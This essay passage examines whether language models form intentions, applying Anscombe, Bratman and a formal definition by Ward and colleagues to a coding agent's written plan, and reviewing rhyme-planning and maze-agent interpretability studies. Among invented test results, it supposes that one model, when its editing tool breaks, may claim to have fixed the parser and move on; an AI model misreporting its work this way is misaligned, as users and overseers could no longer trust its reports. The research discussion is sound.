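In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that intentional acts are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense of "What is your reason for doing that?" The question doesn't apply if the agent can truthfully answer "I didn't know I was doing that", but it still applies if the agent answers "for no particular reason".

An act can be intentional under one description and not under another. Suppose someone asks the model why it is opening the parser. It could answer that it wants to change the order of the day and the month and, if asked why again, that it wants the dates to come out right. Each answer gives a further aim. The edit also makes the file three characters longer. If the model didn't know this, the question "why?" doesn't apply to lengthening the file, even though that is the same edit as fixing the parser.

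Anscombe also distinguished intentions from predictions by the kind of reason given for them. Someone who says "I'm going to be sick" can support this with evidence, such as how her stomach feels, whereas someone who says "I'm going for a walk" supports it by saying why a walk is worth taking. So an investigator could ask the model to justify line 3 and see whether it cites its past behaviour or what the tests would reveal. As with line 4, though, the stated reason might not be the actual one.

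The distinction between predicting an action and intending it is also harder to draw for language models. If a model gives a high probability to the command that reruns the tests, it will probably write that command, so its predictions about its own text help to make themselves true. This doesn't rule out intentions, and the philosopher David Velleman has argued that human intentions are themselves a kind of self-fulfilling expectation. But a state that represents rerunning the tests and leads to rerunning them could be only a prediction, so we need to know what else the state does before we can call it an intention.

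### Bratman's account of plans

Michael Bratman described several other roles of intentions in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Suppose that Ines intends to take the train to Lisbon on Friday. She may also have wanted to spend Friday at home, but her intention settles what she will do. It resists reconsideration, so she doesn't deliberate again when she hears that Saturday's train is slightly cheaper. It also requires her to take the necessary means, such as buying a ticket, and to reject incompatible options, such as a dinner at home on Friday evening.

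According to *Agents and Philosophy*, Bratman's plans are also partial, because they leave details open, and hierarchical, because they break large goals into smaller ones. Line 3 is partial in this sense, since the model can fix the parser in several ways. Bratman's work inspired belief-desire-intention systems, which are programs that typically store their intentions as separate entries. A language model has no such entries, so we have to use its behaviour and activations to find out whether anything in it plays these roles.

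### Four tests of a written plan

The coding agent in our example has tools, so an investigator can test each role by stopping the run just after line 3, changing one thing, and letting the model continue.

1. **Swap the written plan.** She replaces line 3 with "I will correct the dates in the display code, then rerun the tests", which would also work. In other runs she uses "I will rename the parser, then rerun the tests", which would not. If the written plan settles what the model does, it should follow the first replacement. If it follows plans in order to get the dates right, it should reject the second.
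2. **Block the chosen means.** The tool for editing files stops working. The model should find another way, such as writing a corrected copy of the parser, or ask for help. A broken tool makes a better test than a refused permission, because a well-behaved agent may have good reason to stop when someone refuses it permission.
3. **Offer an incompatible option.** A comment in the display code suggests swapping the day and the month there. The model should not do this as well as fixing the parser, because the two changes would cancel out.
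4. **Supply a good reason to change course.** The user mentions that three other programs rely on the parser and need the month first. The model should now leave the parser alone. For comparison, in other runs she mentions only that the display code is the shorter file, which is a weak reason.

Here are invented results for three models, with 100 runs in each row.

| What changed after line 3 | What the investigator counted | Model A | Model B | Model C |
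|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fixed the parser and reran the tests | 95 | 92 | 97 |
| A workable new plan | Changed the display code | 90 | 93 | 96 |
| A useless new plan | Only renamed the parser | 7 | 78 | 94 |
| Broken editing tool | Found another way or asked for help | 88 | 21 | 3 |
| Comment suggesting the other change | Made both changes | 4 | 47 | 2 |
| Weak reason to change course | Left the parser alone | 6 | 55 | 1 |
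| Good reason to change course | Left the parser alone | 86 | 61 | 2 |

Model A's results suggest an intention. Model B seems merely to continue the text. It follows whatever it read last and responds in nearly the same way to the good reason and the weak one (a difference of six runs could easily be chance). When the tool breaks, it might write that it has fixed the parser and move on. Model C follows the written steps as a script, whatever happens.

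The first two rows don't distinguish between any of the models. Model C also does as well as model A with the comment and the weak reason, because it ignores everything after the plan, including distractions. An investigator who tested only whether the model sticks to its plan would therefore mistake a rigid script for a firm intention.

Model A could still get these results without having a plan. It might decide afresh at every step and keep reaching the same conclusion because its reasons haven't changed. To check, the investigator could make the remark about the display code being shorter before the model writes line 3 instead of afterwards. If the model then plans to change the display code in 40 runs out of 100, but switches to it in only 6 when the remark comes after line 3, having a plan makes a difference. If the number is about 6 in both cases, the remark has little effect whenever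 it is made, and the test can't show whether the plan resists reconsideration.

### A formal definition of intention

The tests leave open which of an act's effects the model intends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. If he were sure to get the money without the fire, he would have no reason to start it, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

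To apply this to line 3, suppose the model gains 10 points if the dates are right and loses 1 point for the effort of editing the parser. Editing is then worth 9 points and doing nothing is worth 0. If the dates were guaranteed to come out right even if the model did nothing, doing nothing would be worth 10 points, which is at least as good as 9, so the model edits the parser with the intention of getting the dates right. The edit also gives the file a new time stamp. If only the time stamp were guaranteed, doing nothing would still be worth 0, so the model doesn't intend to change the time stamp.

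In general, the agent follows a policy π when it could have followed another policy π′. It intends the outcomes Y if

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π],

where U is what the agent values and E is the expected value given its own beliefs. No smaller set of outcomes may satisfy the condition. This last requirement excludes side effects when an agent has several reasons, none of which would be enough by itself.

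We rarely know what a model values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version, in which the investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that chooses the best policy however its environment changes and departs from its usual policy only when it gains by it. Their first example is an agent trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers put a coin right in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so it hadn't been running there to get the coin.

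They also tried the method on GPT-4. When they told it to make the user say "banana", it gave hints about a yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana, but not when the user mentioned an apple. These were demonstrations with single conversations, not an experiment that counted how often each result occurred.

Another case shows how the method can go wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. According to the definition, this change meant that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues point out that the remark may have revealed what the instructions were for, or made GPT-4 put more weight on avoiding harm. An investigator who guarantees an outcome therefore has to avoid giving the model other information that could change its behaviour.

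The second half of line 3 is easier to test. The model presumably plans to rerun the tests to find out whether the fix worked. The investigator could have the system run them automatically after every edit and show the model the results. If the model then skips its own run, it probably planned that run to get the results. If it runs them again anyway, it may be following a fixed routine, or it may not trust the automatic results.

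Ward and colleagues say their definition concerns the intention with which an agent acts, not an intention for the future, but line 3 is about the future. They believe they capture commitment because a policy also covers the agent's later decisions. That assumes the agent will keep to its policy, which is what Bratman's tests are meant to check. So the definition seems better suited to explaining why the model edits the parser than to showing that, at line 3, it already intends to rerun the tests.

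### Representations that resemble intentions

Goals are hard to find with probes, because they don't have to match the facts, but researchers have found some internal states that resemble intentions. The philosopher Iwan Williams assesses two kinds of them in "Intention-like representations in language models?". In the abstract, which appears on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams*, he calls the result mixed. He explains his five criteria in AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Do Language Models Have Intentions?*:

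- Intentions direct behaviour instead of describing the world.
- They can concern the next second or the next decade.
- They can be detailed or vague.
- They commit the agent to one option.
- They guide further planning.

His first candidate is the function vector, a pattern of activations that makes a model perform a type of task. Eric Todd and colleagues found one for opposites by giving a model pairs like "rich, poor" and "young, old". When they inserted the pattern while the model was processing the word "common", with no examples, the model answered "rare". His second candidate is the output feature, an internal feature that makes the model more likely to produce a particular output.

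Williams thinks that both do fairly well on distance in time and on vagueness, and that output features show some planning. Both also seem to direct behaviour, but he has two reservations. The patterns can be active while the model is only processing a prompt, so their role then may be to describe. And if training only rewarded the model for predicting existing text, it may not have selected the patterns for directing behaviour, even if they now do so.

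Commitment is the criterion for intention that these features fit least well. When a model is about to write a rhyme, features for several possible words are active at once, and all of them influence what it writes. A person can want several incompatible things but shouldn't intend them all. So these features seem more like desires, although Williams allows that researchers may yet find another representation of only the chosen word.

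One should also check how a paper uses the word "intention". *Intention Collapse* (2026) uses it for the model's whole internal state before it produces any text. The model also has such a state before lines 1 and 2, so having one before line 3 doesn't show that line 3 expresses an intention in Bratman's sense.

### Planning a rhyme

Williams's example of an output feature comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit. The features for "rabbit" and other possible rhymes became active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". According to Anthropic's summary, when they injected "green", the model wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. The same kind of intervention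 at other positions had no effect.

This is good evidence that the model represented a likely ending in advance, which researchers call forward planning. But to count as a plan in Bratman's sense, the ending should also lead the model to choose suitable words leading up to it, which researchers call backward planning.

Later findings on backward planning conflict. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reports that adding a pattern of activations altered both forward and backward planning in all of them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found clear forward planning in the larger Qwen-3 models, with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but little backward planning. Pushing a model towards a new rhyme also changed the words in the middle of the line. But when the researchers gave the model those middle words without the push, it returned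 to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. It should have returned less often if the middle words had prepared for the new rhyme. The figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used only couplets that the model had originally rhymed correctly.

The same push could change the ending and the middle words separately, in which case the middle words would not be a means to the ending. This may be why the two studies seem to disagree. Similarly, in our example, the model may open the parser because it plans to fix it, or the diagnosis may make opening the parser and fixing it each likely on its own.

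*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes positions in the text where a model carries information about a coming rhyme from positions where it uses that information. A position is compatible with planning if a probe can read the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. It is a causally active planning site only if replacing the activations at that position with those from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output towards that rhyme.

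### Walking through a maze

When a model plans a rhyme for the end of a line, nothing obstructs it as it carries out the plan. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that had to act in a simple environment. GPT-OSS-20B received a text map of a maze, between 7 and 15 squares wide, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

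Reflecting or rotating the maze did not significantly change the model's performance, so it wasn't just favouring certain directions. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time, which looks like taking the means to an end. But when the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. In those runs it acted more like model C than like an agent that fetches a key to open a door.

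They also trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the model's activations, and it identified about 70% of the squares correctly. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the reconstructed one, so the model may have made some of these mistakes because it was pursuing the goal with a mistaken view of the maze. However, some of these moves would be right on the reconstructed map by chance, since in open areas two of the four directions often lead towards the goal.

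Arghal and colleagues looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted all ten at once, so it could not use its prediction of one move to work out the next. The table shows how often it predicted the first moves exactly.

| Moves | Before the model reasoned | After the model reasoned | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
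| First five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The activations therefore contain some information about several future moves. But 7.3% is still low, and random guessing is easy to beat because an agent crossing an open area often repeats the same move.

It is also unclear whether the model uses this information. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers inserted activations from mazes in which they had moved the agent or the goal. The model's choice of moves changed only when they did this in every layer at once, and only at the tokens for the map or just before the model's answer. Inserting activations in a single layer, at the positions where their probes had worked, had no effect. By the standard of *Where's the Plan?*, their evidence is compatible with planning but does not identify a causally active planning site.

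Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the model's activations encode from the overall route to the next move. Alternatively, the model may no longer need to store the route in its activations because the route is already written in the reasoning trace.

### A plan that exists only in the text

Someone who writes a shopping list and then forgets what is on it still intends to buy those things, because she remembers that she means to buy whatever is on the list. Similarly, the model might have a general disposition to carry out the plans in its text, and line 3 would supply the particular plan. The instance lasts long enough to have such a disposition.

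Even if an assistant wrote the shopping list, it is the shopper's own plan mainly because it serves her aims and she would correct it if it didn't. If somebody adds forty lemons as a joke, she will probably stop and wonder why she needs them. The useless plan to rename the parser tests the models in a similar way. Model A rejects it, while model C carries it out.

The comparison is imperfect because the shopper has many aims that are not on any list, whereas much of what the model could check line 3 against, such as the user's request and line 1, is in the same text. An investigator who changed these as well might remove the model's reasons for objecting. But training has also given the model general tendencies that don't depend on one conversation, such as trying to make programs work. If the model still objects to a pointless plan after these changes, something besides the text is guiding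 it.

An investigator can also test whether the plan exists only in the text. Suppose line 3 continues "and I'll save the old parser as heron.py", a name the model could not work out again from the program. The investigator leaves the activations at the next few tokens unchanged but prevents all later tokens from drawing directly on line 3. If the model still saves the file as heron.py, it must have passed the name on through those activations. If it uses another name, the original name was available only from line 3.

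A representationalist would care about the result, but an interpretationist could say that the model intended to use that name whatever the result, just as the shopper intends to buy things she has forgotten.

### Whether an artefact can have ends

One argument against treating line 3 as an intention is that models are artefacts, and artefacts have only the goals of the people who make or use them. *ChatGPT is bullshit, my philosophical commentary* quotes a related argument that the most obvious difference between a human mind and a language model is that most human goals, starting with basic ones like the desire for food, have nothing to do with language.

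However, people can have a goal even if it came from somewhere else. Natural selection gave people hunger, but a plan to cook dinner still belongs to the cook. A programmer who repairs a parser on her manager's orders still intends to repair it. In our example, the user wanted the right dates but may never have thought about tests, so if anyone intends to rerun them, it is the model.

A defender of the objection can answer that the programmer goes along with her manager because she has other ends, such as earning a living or helping her colleagues, and that the model may have no comparable ends. Bratman's four roles don't require an agent to have ends that matter to it, so even model A's results would not show that it has any. But they would show that its plan explains what it does. The objection therefore seems stronger against blaming a model for its plans, or thinking it loses something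 when they fail, than against using its intentions to predict its behaviour.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a model's outputs need certain kinds of intention behind them to have literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have the right kinds. If they are right, line 3 does not literally state a plan. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) suggests that one way to understand the question of intentions is to ask whether models do any goal-directed planning when they produce language. The couplets are some evidence that they do. But planning which word to end on is not the same as intending to mean something by it, so this evidence doesn't refute Hattiangadi and Schoubye. A model could also intend to rerun the tests without meaning anything by line 3, as an animal can presumably intend to reach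 food without meaning anything by its movements.

### Whether sampling can be choosing

The other argument against calling a stated plan an intention starts from the random draw that produces each token. Suppose that the model would have planned to fix the parser in 60 runs out of 100 and to change the display code in the other 40. The plan to fix the parser then seems to be a result of the draw rather than the model's choice.

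But chance can determine which intention someone forms. A traveller who can't decide between two equally good trains may toss a coin to choose one and then firmly intend to take it. This is an intention because of how she treats it afterwards. The couplet has no such later stage, because the model carries out its plan by writing the word it draws. Line 3, however, comes well before the tests, so the draw can settle what the model will do later. If the model fixes the parser in 95 out of 100 runs once line 3 is in the text, the draw has turned a weak preference into something much more like a commitment.

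A plan may still be an intention if it was settled by a random process that the planner didn't choose. Unlike the traveller, who chose to toss the coin, the model didn't choose to be sampled. But a person doesn't choose the random activity in her brain that may tip a close decision. Developers can also turn sampling off, so that the model always writes the most probable token, and it would be odd if this setting determined whether the model had intentions.

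A more serious worry is that the draws continue after line 3. If the model has a 1% chance of dropping its plan for no reason at each of 20 steps, it will complete the plan only 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82% of the time. People lose track of their plans too, but they often notice and return to them. An investigator could test whether the model does too by making it open an unrelated file halfway through the repair. If it closes the file and goes back to the parser, its plan has survived an unlucky draw, but if it starts editing the unrelated file, the plan lasted only until an unlucky draw.
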